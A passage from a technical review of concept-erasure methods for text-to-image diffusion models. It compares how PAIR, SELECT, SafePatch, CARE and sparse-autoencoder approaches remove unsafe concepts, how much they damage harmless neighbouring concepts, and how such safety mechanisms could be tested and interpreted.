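$W_0$ is the original matrix, $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller matrices, and $m$ sets the length of each column. The double bars stand for the column lengths before $m$ is applied. This adapter, called DoRA, separates each column's length from its direction. Kim and colleagues found that large changes in direction were associated with a loss of structure in the pictures.

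To choose the starting values of $B$ and $A$, they calculate the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the training loss responds to small changes in a weight. They do this once for the unsafe pictures ($F^u$) and once for the safe ones ($F^s$), and give each row $i$ of the matrix the importance

$$I_i = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{F^u_{ij}}{F^s_{ij}}}$$

(The actual formula adds a small constant to avoid division by zero.) A row scores high if it matters much more for the unsafe pictures than for their safe counterparts. The adapter starts from an approximation of $W_0$ that is most accurate in the high-scoring rows. Kim and colleagues call the combination FiDoRA.

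### How much the pairs contribute

Kim and colleagues combined two training targets with three ways of changing the weights. LoRA is a simpler adapter without separate column lengths. The nudity column shows how often ImageGuard flagged pictures generated from I2P prompts. It flagged 51.00% of the unprotected model's pictures. SSIM compares each picture with the unprotected model's version.

| What the training changes | Target | Nudity | SSIM | FID | CLIP score |
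|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole U-Net | ESD | 8.00% | 74.61 | 18.65 | 25.32 |
| The whole U-Net | Paired | 6.67% | 75.07 | 18.63 | 25.71 |
| LoRA | ESD | 12.00% | 74.78 | 20.89 | 25.08 |
| LoRA | Paired | 4.33% | 73.50 | 19.06 | 24.74 |
| FiDoRA | ESD | 6.33% | 75.01 | 18.63 | 25.44 |
| FiDoRA | Paired | 2.67% | 75.11 | 16.93 | 25.10 |

The paired target reduced nudity in all three cases, but its effect on the rest of the picture was small and mixed. When the whole U-Net changed, all the scores improved slightly. With LoRA, the pictures kept less of their original structure, and with FiDoRA, the CLIP score fell. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 pictures, in which case the drop from 8.00% to 6.67% would be only four pictures.

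Another experiment suggests that the unsafe pictures may have mattered more than their contrast with the safe ones. ESD starts each round of training with a partly denoised image that the model being edited has just generated, whereas PAIR adds noise to a stored unsafe picture. When Kim and colleagues used ESD's starting procedure instead, the nudity rate rose from 2.67% to 6.33%, the same as for FiDoRA with ESD's target.

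They also varied the number and quality of the pairs. A "wrong" pair in the table has two unsafe pictures, two safe ones, or one of each in the wrong order.

| Training pairs | Nudity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.67% | 75.78 |
| 500 | 3.33% | 74.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.67% | 75.11 |
| 10,000 | 2.33% | 75.05 |
| 1,000, of which 250 wrong | 3.33% | 75.09 |
| 1,000, of which 500 wrong | 4.67% | 75.19 |
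| 1,000, all wrong | 11.33% | 78.12 |
| 1,000, with safe pictures from a weaker editor | 5.00% | 74.21 |

PAIR needs far fewer pairs than SafePatch, perhaps because it removes one concept instead of several kinds of harm. Wrong pairs made the erasure less complete but did not reduce SSIM, which was highest when all the pairs were wrong, probably because the edit then changed the pictures less. Even with all the pairs wrong, nudity was well below 51.00%, because the text half of the training still distinguished unsafe from safe prompts.

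Kim and colleagues came closest to testing loose matching when they replaced RealEdit with a cruder method, having Stable Diffusion redraw each unsafe picture with a negative prompt. Nudity nearly doubled, while SSIM fell by less than one point. Pair quality thus had a clearer effect on removing the concept than on preserving everything else, although preservation is the main argument for strict matching.

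PAIR also left less nudity than ESD on three other generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and Flux. It kept more of the original structure than ESD on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (an SSIM of 82.03 against 75.97) but less on SDXL (85.30 against 89.07).

### Choosing the counterfactual in words

Methods such as UCE need no pictures. Their counterfactual pair is the name of the erased concept and the name of a replacement. In *Beyond Fixed Anchors*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present SELECT, which chooses the replacement automatically. They recommend a "sibling-exclusive" concept, which belongs to the same category as the erased concept but has different defining features. SELECT chose an excavator to replace a garbage truck and Batman to replace Spider-Man.

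A language model first lists candidates. SELECT then removes those that call to mind the same things as the erased concept. For "blood", these might be the words "red", "wound" and "stain". BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, estimates how likely such words are in sentences like "A key visual cue of blood is …". Each candidate $a$ for the erased concept $c$ gets the score

$$U(a, c) = \frac{S(a, c)}{S(c, c)}$$

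where $S(a, c)$ is the average probability of the words associated with $c$ when the sentence names $a$. SELECT keeps the candidates with the lowest scores, since a prompt that mentions a wound could otherwise bring the blood back.

It then puts each remaining candidate into prompts written for the erased concept and checks how natural they sound:

$$\text{CoS}(a, c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{\text{PPL}(p)}{\text{PPL}(p^a)}$$

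$P$ is the set of prompts, $p^a$ is prompt $p$ with the candidate in place of the erased concept, and PPL is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the replacement, and the runners-up join the list of concepts to preserve. Selection takes about four seconds per concept. Another method, such as MACE or SPEED (which, like UCE, calculates its edit from a formula), then changes the weights.

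In a test with nine objects, Zhang and colleagues used SPEED with three kinds of replacement. The table shows how often CLIP recognized each kind of object in the pictures.

| Replacement | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.94% | 49.48% | 91.36% | 94.56% |
| "Ground" | 35.61% | 44.07% | 91.62% | 94.64% |
| Chosen by SELECT | 0.50% | 7.63% | 92.53% | 96.98% |

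The replacement clearly matters for erasure, but the small advantage on similar objects is harder to interpret because SELECT also had a better preservation list. When erasing "cat", it protected raccoon, lion, tiger, bear and wolf, while the other two versions protected piano, keyboard, toaster, microphone and projector. Zhang and colleagues show sample pictures made without SELECT's list but report no scores for them.

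Their experiment with 100 erased celebrities is fairer, because every version protected the same 100 other people. With SPEED, using a similar celebrity as the replacement instead of "a person" reduced recognition of the erased celebrities from 24.2% to 12.7%, while recognition of the protected ones fell slightly, from 89.3% to 88.7%. With MACE, recognition fell from 2.49% to 1.57% for the erased celebrities and from 79.02% to 76.88% for the protected ones. The better replacement therefore made the erasure more complete but did not reduce its effect on other people.

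Zhang and colleagues also compared types of replacement on ten concepts. Unrelated replacements weakened the model's response to the erased concept by 25.3% and to similar concepts by 4.5%. Sibling-exclusive replacements weakened these responses by 15.5% and 2.3%. Replacements closer to the original thus did less damage to similar concepts but erased the target concept less strongly.

The replacements for nudity, "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" and a gardener planting flowers in a public park, are much less minimal because they add an occupation and a setting. The table compares them with "a person wearing clothes". FID and CLIP score are measured on harmless COCO captions. The unprotected model had 647 NudeNet detections.

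| Editing method | Replacement | NudeNet detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | Person wearing clothes | 75 | 25.77 | 30.30 |
| SPEED | Gardener | 15 | 31.55 | 28.26 |
| MACE | Person wearing clothes | 80 | 9.20 | 29.65 |
| MACE | Gardener | 33 | 14.28 | 29.06 |

Training on the gardener pair removed more nudity but did more damage to harmless pictures with both methods. The added damage could have come from extra differences between the two halves of the pair spreading to other pictures, or from stronger erasure. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

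### Separating the data from the isolation

SafePatch differs from ESD in both its training data and its architecture, so a comparison between them can't show which of the two makes the difference. The methods fall into four groups:

| | No matched pairs | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Original weights change** | ESD | PAIR, SELECT |
| **Original weights stay frozen** | Receler | SafePatch |

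In the first row, Kim and colleagues' results show that pairs can improve erasure without any isolation. In the first column, moving ESD's training into separate erasers in the Receler experiment undid only a small part of the damage to other objects. Neither the paired data nor the isolation had a large effect on preservation when tested alone. They might work better together, but Meng and colleagues didn't test SafePatch with only one of them.

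Their own dataset would allow a direct test. A developer could remove SafePatch from the loss and train the generator's weights instead:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_u)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

This is ordinary fine-tuning on safe pictures with unsafe captions. If it used the same pairs, Flickr30k photographs and number of iterations as SafePatch, any advantage SafePatch still had would come from its module and safety instruction rather than the data. Giving the fine-tuned generator the same instruction as extra text would help separate the effect of the module from that of the instruction.

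## Measuring damage to harmless images

To compare SafePatch with fine-tuning, a developer needs to measure reliably how much each damages harmless images. Meng and colleagues call the quality loss from a safety mechanism the "safety tax". They attribute it to concept entanglement, in which concepts overlap inside a model, so that suppressing one alters others. If they are right, the damage should be worst for concepts close to the erased one, but the usual tests on everyday scenes include few of these.

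### Overlap in two dimensions

Inside a generator, a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a space of vectors. Erasing one concept doesn't affect another if their directions are perpendicular. But a space of vectors with 768 numbers each has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a generator can draw far more concepts than that, so they can't all be perpendicular. Concepts that look alike also share features.

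Suppose the concept to erase is $t = (1, 0)$. A simple erasure subtracts from every vector $v$ the part that points along $t$:

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot t}{t \cdot t}\,t$$

A neighboring concept at (0.6, 0.8) moves to (0, 0.8), losing everything it shared with the target. An unrelated concept at (0, 1) stays the same because it shares nothing with the target. If the target is "cat" and the neighbor is "tiger", the model may still draw a large striped animal but get its face wrong.

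Now suppose a separate module makes the same correction, but only when it detects the target. It measures the cosine similarity between each vector and $t$ and corrects the vector if the similarity is above a threshold. The table adds a paraphrase of the target, which the module should also correct.

| Input | Vector | Similarity to target | Always correct | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
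| Target | (1, 0) | 1.0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Neighbor | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0, 0.8) | Unchanged | (0, 0.8) |
| Paraphrase of the target | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | (0, 0.87) | Unchanged | (0, 0.87) |
| Unrelated concept | (0, 1) | 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The higher threshold leaves the neighbor intact but misses the paraphrase. Any threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase, including the lower one, also damages the neighbor, because the paraphrase is less similar to the target than the neighbor is.

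Architectural isolation keeps the safety function separate from the weights that draw the picture, so damage to harmless images depends on detection errors rather than on overlap between concepts in those weights. The frozen generator can still draw a harmless concept that resembles an unsafe one as well as before, but the user sees that result only if the safety module doesn't intervene. The module makes the same kinds of mistakes as a filter, except that a false alarm alters the picture instead of blocking it. SafePatch has to learn in training to tell unsafe concepts from similar harmless ones.

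A method can look harmless because its cautious detector rarely acts. Chen and colleagues' benchmark of 13 methods includes one example, SPM, which trains small adapters and weakens their effect when a prompt is far in meaning from the erased concept. On harmless prompts, SPM's images matched the text better than any other method's, but it removed only 5.5% of the unsafe images.

### Choosing what to subtract

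A developer can also reduce the overlap itself. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, present CARE, which builds on AdaVD. AdaVD applies the subtraction above to the values in cross-attention, with a gradual gate in place of a hard threshold:

$$\delta(x) = \frac{s}{1 + e^{-p(x - \epsilon)}}$$

Here $x$ is the similarity to the target, $\epsilon$ the point at which the gate is half open, $p$ its steepness and $s$ the maximum strength. CARE keeps this gate but subtracts along a different direction, $d$, which it calculates from the target $t$ and a small set of concepts to protect:

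$$d = \left(\frac{1}{M}B^TB + \gamma I\right)^{-1}t$$

The rows of $B$ are the values of the $M$ protected concepts. A small $\gamma$ favors preservation, and a very large $\gamma$ recovers AdaVD's direction.

In the example, if the neighbor is on the protected list and $\gamma$ is close to zero, $d$ points along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the neighbor. The neighbor stays at (0.6, 0.8), but the target shrinks only to (0.36, 0.48), the part it shares with the neighbor. Protecting a close neighbor therefore makes the erasure less complete. The gate stays closed for the unrelated concept at (0, 1), which the new direction would otherwise change.

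Upman and colleagues tested CARE by erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the table, a lower CLIP score for Snoopy means more complete erasure. FID apparently measures how much pictures of other subjects differ from the unmodified model's.

| Method | Snoopy (CLIP score) | Mickey Mouse (FID) | Dog (FID) | Legislator (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.51 | – | – | – |
| SLD | 27.84 | 48.12 | 41.95 | 49.08 |
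| MACE | 20.78 | 118.01 | 43.27 | 65.97 |
| AdaVD | 20.28 | 5.72 | 2.32 | 6.07 |
| CARE | 19.42 | 4.43 | 1.95 | 5.32 |

SLD, AdaVD and CARE all leave the generator's weights frozen, but SLD changed other subjects far more than the other two and hardly removed Snoopy. Where and when a method intervenes evidently matters more than whether it freezes the weights. CARE improved on AdaVD only slightly. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, CARE preserved other subjects better than AdaVD but removed Mickey less completely, with a CLIP score of 22.55 compared with AdaVD's 19.93. They copied the figures for the older methods from AdaVD's evaluation, and at least one other team has got much worse results with AdaVD.

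### EraseBench: testing the neighbors

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested whether real generators show this pattern. Most of the team worked at Google, and they presented the paper at the computer vision conference ICCV. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has more than 100 concepts in four kinds of relationship:

- Objects that look alike, such as a cat and a tiger.
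- Artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne.
- Members of the same category, such as a goldfish and a guppy.
- Things that people usually mention together, such as the sun and the moon.

A language model proposed neighbors for the benchmark, and people removed any concept that image generators already struggled to draw. Amara and colleagues erased each main concept from Stable Diffusion with five methods. They then generated ten pictures for each of at least ten prompts per concept and checked whether CLIP could recognize the requested subject. The results for the first two relationships are averages over 10 objects and 15 artists.

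| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

Every method caused spillover, meaning measured damage to concepts it was not meant to remove. UCE caused the least, but it left the object it was meant to erase recognizable in 41.8% of pictures. Receler did the most damage to similar artists even though it leaves the generator's weights frozen, so freezing the weights doesn't by itself prevent spillover.

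The object columns allow a fairer comparison between Receler and AdvUnlearn, which edits the text encoder and leaves the generator frozen. Both removed the target almost equally well, and both lowered recognition of similar objects to about 65%. On this evidence, keeping the generator frozen did not change how much similar objects were damaged.

Erasing "cat" shows how local the damage can be:

| Method | Tiger | Lynx | Panther | House |
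|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 84% | 100% |
| UCE | 90% | 69% | 68% | 100% |
| MACE | 86% | 69% | 45% | 100% |
| ESD | 94% | 75% | 42% | 100% |
| AdvUnlearn | 99% | 74% | 77% | 100% |
| Receler | 27% | 12% | 15% | 100% |

A test of Receler that used only pictures of houses would show no side effects. Huang and colleagues found much less damage in their own test of Receler, perhaps because the objects they used were less alike than a cat and a tiger. Receler's adversarial training may also have made it respond to anything catlike.

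AdvUnlearn preserved the wild cats well, but its erasure was incomplete. CLIP still recognized a kitten in 87% of the pictures whose prompts asked for one. EraseBench therefore also tests other names and descriptions of the target. ESD and AdvUnlearn removed a named artist's style about equally well, but when a prompt described the style without the name, CLIP recognized it in 61.9% of ESD's pictures and 37.4% of AdvUnlearn's. ESD preserved similar artists better, perhaps partly because its erasure was narrower.

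### Recognizable but worse

A picture can show the right animal with a misplaced leg. To detect such flaws, Amara and colleagues used RAHF, a model that predicts how people would rate an image. Its score for freedom from visual flaws fell from 87.7 to 72.4 after UCE erased "cat", about as much as after MACE or AdvUnlearn. UCE had mostly kept similar objects recognizable, so the recognition test understated the damage.

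A language model also turned each prompt into questions and answered them from the picture. Across 6,246 prompt-picture pairs, the average score for concepts that should have survived fell from 77.6 to 74.3 with UCE, 68.6 with AdvUnlearn and 67.9 with MACE. All three drops were statistically significant.

Eleven people each compared 50 pairs of pictures, with one picture in each pair from the original model and the other from a model edited with UCE. They judged overall quality, distortion and how well the pictures matched the prompt, and could choose "neutral". They preferred the original model on all three, though they chose "neutral" almost as often when judging the match with the prompt. The participants all came from the researchers' own institution, and the study covered only visually similar concepts.

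Adding neighbors such as tigers and panthers to the preservation list reduced the damage, but some distortions remained. As the list grew, the erased concept, cat, gradually came back. The same conflict arose in the two-dimensional example, where leaving the neighbor intact required keeping the part of the target that the neighbor shared.

Amara and colleagues score each method by the harmonic mean of its results for erasure, coverage of paraphrases and preservation. For objects, Receler scores best at 77.6, even though it lost almost 20 percentage points on similar objects. Preservation gets only a third of the weight, which may suit someone removing illegal content but not an illustrator who needs harmless images, such as tigers. Developers should look at the three results separately.

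### Side effects beyond the neighbors

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Findings of EMNLP, 2025), Saha, Saha and colleagues study other kinds of damage with a benchmark called SEE. They combined 79 everyday objects in 11 categories with three sizes, colors and materials. This gave 64 prompts per object, such as "An image of a small red metallic chair", and 5,056 in all. They tested UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn on Stable Diffusion, with four pictures per prompt. CLIP and three models that answer questions about images checked whether each picture showed the requested concept.

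About 92% of the unedited model's pictures showed the concepts that erasure should leave intact. After erasure, the rate fell to 65–68% for UCE and 53–60% for the other five methods. Concepts closer to the erased one were damaged more, as in EraseBench. For example, models could no longer draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased.

The two benchmarks' results differ on how far the damage spreads. In EraseBench's detailed results for "cat", "goat" and "seal", every method kept houses and hot air balloons at 100%. SEE's average covers everything outside the erased concept and its variants, so a drop of 25 percentage points or more is hard to explain by damage to a few close neighbors. One possible reason for the difference is that SEE also erases combinations such as "blue couch", which overlap with both couches and blue things. EraseBench's two unrelated concepts are also too few to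 prove that nothing else changed.

SEE also measures attribute leakage, in which a property of the erased object moves to something else in the picture. Saha and colleagues used prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". The unedited model gave the second object the first one's property in 35–36% of pictures. After erasure, this happened in 52–62%. A picture with two blue plants and no couch would pass a test that only checks whether the couch is gone and a plant is present.

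An erasure can damage harmless neighboring concepts and still miss part of its target. After "vehicle" was erased, every method tested still produced images in which CLIP detected a vehicle more than 91% of the time when the prompts named particular vehicles. Erasing an object's many variants one by one worked better than erasing them all at once.

### SafePatch on everyday scenes

Meng and colleagues cite both EraseBench and SEE as evidence of entanglement, but they don't test SafePatch on either. Their evidence that it avoids the safety tax consists mainly of average scores on harmless COCO captions:

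| Method | Original weights | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.22 | 31.28 |
| SafePatch | Frozen | 24.90 | 31.46 |
| SLD, weak | Frozen | 26.68 | 31.23 |
| SLD, maximum | Frozen | 36.46 | 29.10 |
| ESD | Changed | 24.58 | 30.41 |
| SafeGen | Changed | 29.96 | 30.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Retrained | 24.01 | 31.47 |

SafePatch clearly does no large damage to everyday scenes on average, and it beats SafeGen and the strongest setting of SLD on both scores. ESD has a better FID than SafePatch, but its CLIP score is 1.05 points lower. That CLIP difference is the table's best evidence for SafePatch, since both methods removed similar amounts of nudity in Meng and colleagues' other tests. Judged by FID alone, however, editing the weights with ESD did not damage harmless images. Meng and colleagues also write that SafePatch has the highest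 CLIP score, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 0.01 higher.

SafePatch scores slightly better than the unprotected model on both measures. A module that stayed "silent" on harmless prompts would produce the same pictures as the unprotected model from the same starting noise, and so get the same scores. Either the two tests used different noise or SafePatch changed the pictures. Its training on Flickr30k photographs could have made its pictures more like the COCO photographs, which would improve FID.

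The differences may also be too small to be meaningful. The table gives one value per method and no margin of error. Meng and colleagues report a CLIP score of 31.47 for unprotected Stable Diffusion 2.1 in this table but 31.25 in their test of SafePatch on other generators. This 0.22 difference is larger than SafePatch's 0.18 lead over the unprotected model, although the two tests may have used different prompts or settings. On SDXL, adding SafePatch lowered the CLIP score from 34.58 to 34.35, which is slight damage if the gain on version 1.4 counts as an improvement.

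FID is even harder to interpret because it depends on the number of pictures. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) gives the same unprotected model an FID of 115.27 with 480 COCO captions and 21.32 with 10,000. After the paper's method erased nudity, the model appeared to improve in the small test, to 108.99, but was slightly worse in the large one, at 21.70.

It is also unclear which version of SafePatch produced the COCO scores, because the table doesn't list it. Meng and colleagues trained one version for several kinds of harm and report nudity results separately. If the COCO scores come from a version trained only for nudity, they don't show how much the broader protection damages harmless images. The scores may also depend on the safety instruction, which the paper doesn't give for harmless captions.

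### What an average over everyday scenes misses

Even precise average scores would not show whether erasing a concept damaged its close neighbors. Suppose a test uses 5,000 captions, and 50 of them concern close neighbors of the erased concept. If the CLIP score for those 50 falls from 31 to 20 and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.11, which is less than the difference between SafePatch and the unprotected model.

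In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to tests on COCO, because most of its concepts are only weakly related to the ones developers erase. They propose a separate measure for harmless things that resemble the target or appear in similar settings, such as a camera when the target is a gun. *Differential Vector Erasure* also mentions that general FID usually varies little with the concept erased. General FID is therefore unlikely to reveal damage to concepts close to the target.

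Other tests have found this kind of damage. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* reports that models could no longer draw a tow truck after several methods erased "garbage truck". Harmless concepts close to nudity include classical statues and gymnasts in leotards, and EraseBench has similar examples. It also pairs "fight" with boxing and "blood" with veins. A safety module could still do well on COCO even if it added clothes to classical statues or refused to draw a boxing match.

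The COCO table therefore shows only that SafePatch does little damage, on average, to images from ordinary prompts. It doesn't show that entanglement has stopped affecting the output, because it hardly tests the concepts where entanglement would matter.

### A fair test

A better comparison would change how researchers choose prompts, tune the methods and judge the pictures.

1. **Use the same starting noise.** Each method should generate pictures from the same prompts, seeds and settings as the unprotected model. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* compares edited pictures with the unedited model's own output using LPIPS, which would be zero for a truly silent module. A second set of pictures from the unprotected model with different seeds would show how much difference chance alone makes.

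2. **Test neighbors separately.** *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) treats related and unrelated concepts as separate goals. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) generates 25 pictures for each concept in the same domain as the target and one for each of 5,000 COCO captions, with both the edited and the original model. Researchers should choose the neighbors in advance and keep them off the methods' preservation lists and out of their training data. Otherwise they measure how well a method protects the concepts it was told about.

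3. **Match the suppression.** Every method should remove the target equally well before anyone compares the damage. This includes paraphrases and indirect descriptions, because a method can otherwise preserve neighbors by erasing only a name.

4. **Ask people.** Raters should see pairs in random order without knowing which method made which picture, and be able to answer that there is no difference. They should judge image quality and agreement with the prompt separately. A different picture isn't necessarily a worse one, since a tiny early correction can move a person to the other side of a room.

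5. **Report the uncertainty.** With 100 pictures per method, a difference between 85% and 80% recognition has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 pictures, it is about 3 points. Using the same seeds will usually make the comparison more precise.

Rankings of methods by image damage can change completely when the methods are compared at the same level of suppression. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, ESD-u had the best FID on COCO, 17.77, but it removed only 5.4% of the unsafe images across four sets of prompts. They had given it a long list of unsafe terms and suggest that it needs different settings for different concepts. Its low FID therefore doesn't show that a version that suppressed unsafe images effectively would leave harmless ones undamaged.

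Methods with several strengths make matching easier. SLD removed 58.4% of the unsafe images at its medium setting, with an FID of 24.02, and 80.2% at its strong setting, with an FID of 27.72. SalUn, which finds the weights most sensitive to unsafe images and retrains them, removed 64.0% with an FID of 24.70. Drawing a straight line between SLD's two settings gives an estimate for SLD at the same suppression:

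$$24.02 + \frac{64.0 - 58.4}{80.2 - 58.4} \times (27.72 - 24.02) \approx 24.97$$

A method that changes the weights and one that leaves them frozen thus do almost the same damage to images of everyday scenes. The estimate assumes that FID rises steadily between the two settings. It doesn't cover neighboring concepts, but the same calculation would work with a neighbor's recognition rate in place of FID. For SafePatch, a developer could vary the strength by multiplying the module's output by a number between 0 and 1, then compare the resulting curve with those of ESD and Receler.

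## Testing whether a safety mechanism can be interpreted

Measurements of image damage show that a safety mechanism has gone wrong, but not why. If SafePatch adds clothes to a classical statue, its developer needs to know what set off the correction and what to change. Meng and colleagues call SafePatch's corrections interpretable, which can mean three different things, each needing its own test.

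| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| One can see where the mechanism acts | Record the size of the correction at every position in several hundred pictures. Compare it with the areas that people mark as unsafe. In harmless pictures, it should be close to zero everywhere. |
| One can say which concept triggered it | Show someone only the mechanism's internal readings and ask them to name the concept. Include harmless lookalikes, such as a boxing match for violence. |
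| One can predict what changing one part will do | Write down which pictures will change and how, then alter the part and check. Repeat with a randomly chosen part for comparison. |

A safety mechanism that passes one of these tests may fail the others. If it alters a person's chest in an image, a map of the change would look the same whether the trigger was nudity or a bloody wound. Even a developer who knows that nudity was the trigger may not know what else will change if they switch off the part of the mechanism responsible.

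### SafePatch's attention maps

The evidence that SafePatch can be interpreted consists of attention maps. A word's attention map shows how much weight cross-attention gives that word at each position in the image being generated. Meng and colleagues compare maps made with and without SafePatch. Without it, the word "lingerie" strongly affects exposed parts of the body. SafePatch weakens this attention and moves it elsewhere, while "face" and "bedroom" still match the face and the room. They conclude that SafePatch corrects unsafe content selectively, and that this explains why it doesn't damage harmless content.

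The maps are some evidence about where SafePatch acts, because a module that blurred the whole picture would probably have disturbed the maps for "face" and "bedroom" too. But they show where the generator uses a word, which isn't necessarily where SafePatch makes its correction. The size of SafePatch's output at each position would be more direct evidence, as would the spatial map it calculates from its safety instruction, but the paper analyzes neither.

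Attention weights also don't measure how much a word contributes to the result, which depends on the word's value as well as its weight. A word with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.05, less than the 0.2 added by a word with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 2. The change in attention may be a result of the correction instead of its cause. Each denoising step starts from the previous step's output, so once SafePatch has begun to cover the body, "lingerie" has less exposed skin to match.

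The maps don't show what triggered a correction either. Meng and colleagues already knew which word was unsafe when they chose what to display, but a developer investigating a mistake has to start from the correction and find its cause. With the prompt "japanese body", the developer would have no unsafe word to choose.

The paper reports no experiment that changes one part of SafePatch, so it doesn't test whether the effect of such a change can be predicted. An easy experiment would keep the same prompt and replace the instruction "Add clothes to the person" with "Remove the blood" or an empty instruction. If the instruction controls the correction, SafePatch should no longer add clothes.

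The number of examples matters too. If five randomly chosen pictures all show the expected pattern, the pattern could still be absent from up to 45% of all pictures, at 95% confidence. If 300 such pictures all show it, that limit falls to 1%. Meng and colleagues show only a few examples and don't explain how they chose them.

### The argument for a separate module

Meng and colleagues also argue more generally that a safety mechanism's corrections should be easier to learn and interpret if the mechanism is a separate module. A generator has to draw everything, and its concepts overlap, so it is hard to tell what any part of it does. A separate module handles only safety and can stay "silent" when no correction is needed.

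One practical advantage of isolating the module is that a developer can record its output directly. With an edited generator, the developer would have to run the original model alongside it and compare the two.

But a module with a simple purpose can still work in a complicated way. SafePatch starts as a copy of the generator's encoder, so it has the same overlapping concepts at first. Training may have simplified them, but the paper doesn't test this. The argument fits Receler's erasers better, since they are tiny compared with the generator and aren't copied from it.

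### Sparse features

Another approach is to make the internal values easier to read. At each position, a layer of the generator holds a long list of numbers, and each number usually contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. For a picture of a cat in front of a brick wall, the sum might be three parts "fur", two parts "whiskers" and one part "brick wall". The items are called features, and "sparse" means only a few are active at once.

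The autoencoder learns its dictionary of features by reconstructing the original numbers as accurately as possible. Researchers name a feature afterward by looking at what activates it, so a name like "fur" is a hypothesis that needs testing.

### SAeUron: sparse features beside a frozen model

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, use such a dictionary to remove concepts from a frozen version of Stable Diffusion. They first published the method in January 2025, and Cywiński and Deja presented it at the machine learning conference ICML that year. Their autoencoder is

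$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers at one position, $z$ the strengths of the features and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b$ are learned weights. TopK keeps the 32 strongest of 20,480 features and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the result.

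To find the features for a concept $c$, Cywiński and Deja compare pictures with the concept ($D_c$) and without it ($D_{\neg c}$) at each denoising step $t$:

$$\text{score}(i, t, c) = \frac{\mu(i, t, D_c)}{\sum_j \mu(j, t, D_c)} - \frac{\mu(i, t, D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu(j, t, D_{\neg c})}$$

Here $\mu(i, t, D)$ is the average strength of feature $i$ over the set $D$. The actual formula adds a small constant to avoid division by zero. If a feature makes up 4% of all activity in cat pictures and 0.5% in other pictures, its score for "cat" is 0.035.

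During generation, the program finds the highest-scoring features wherever they are stronger than average and reverses them:

$$z_i \leftarrow \gamma_c\,\mu(i, t, D_c)\,z_i$$

The multiplier $\gamma_c$ is negative, so the feature pushes the picture away from the concept. For example, with $\gamma_c = -4$ and an average of 0.5, a strength of 2 becomes −4.

Cywiński and Deja offer evidence for all three claims:

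- Heatmaps show where the selected features are active. Features for "butterfly" mark the butterfly whatever the picture's style, and features for a brick style mark the background but not the object.
- A simple classifier could usually tell which object a picture showed from an average of only 1.9 selected features. Cywiński and Deja took the readings from the prediction without text, so that the prompt couldn't give the answer away.
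- When they strengthened the features for a style while generating from an empty prompt, the pictures took on that style.

The last experiment includes an intervention, which SafePatch's evidence lacks, but it shows only selected examples of styles. For objects, the effect of changing a feature seems hard to predict. Cywiński and Deja had to tune the multiplier for each object, from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats.

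The dictionary's features also leave about 18% of the variation in the object layer and 20% in the style layer unexplained, so some information about a concept may be in the part that nobody can inspect.

In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) reran SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 styles. The table compares SAeUron with their own method, SAEmnesia, and with published results for three methods that change the generator's weights.

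| Method | Erased object no longer recognized | Other objects recognized | Styles recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 94.31% | 39.35% | 34.67% |
| ESD | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% |
| SalUn | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |
| SAeUron | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% |

The two sparse methods preserved far more than UCE and ESD. But limiting damage doesn't require readable features: SalUn, which has no sparse features, erased objects about as well as SAeUron and preserved more than either sparse method.

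### BLOCK: sparse features inside the model

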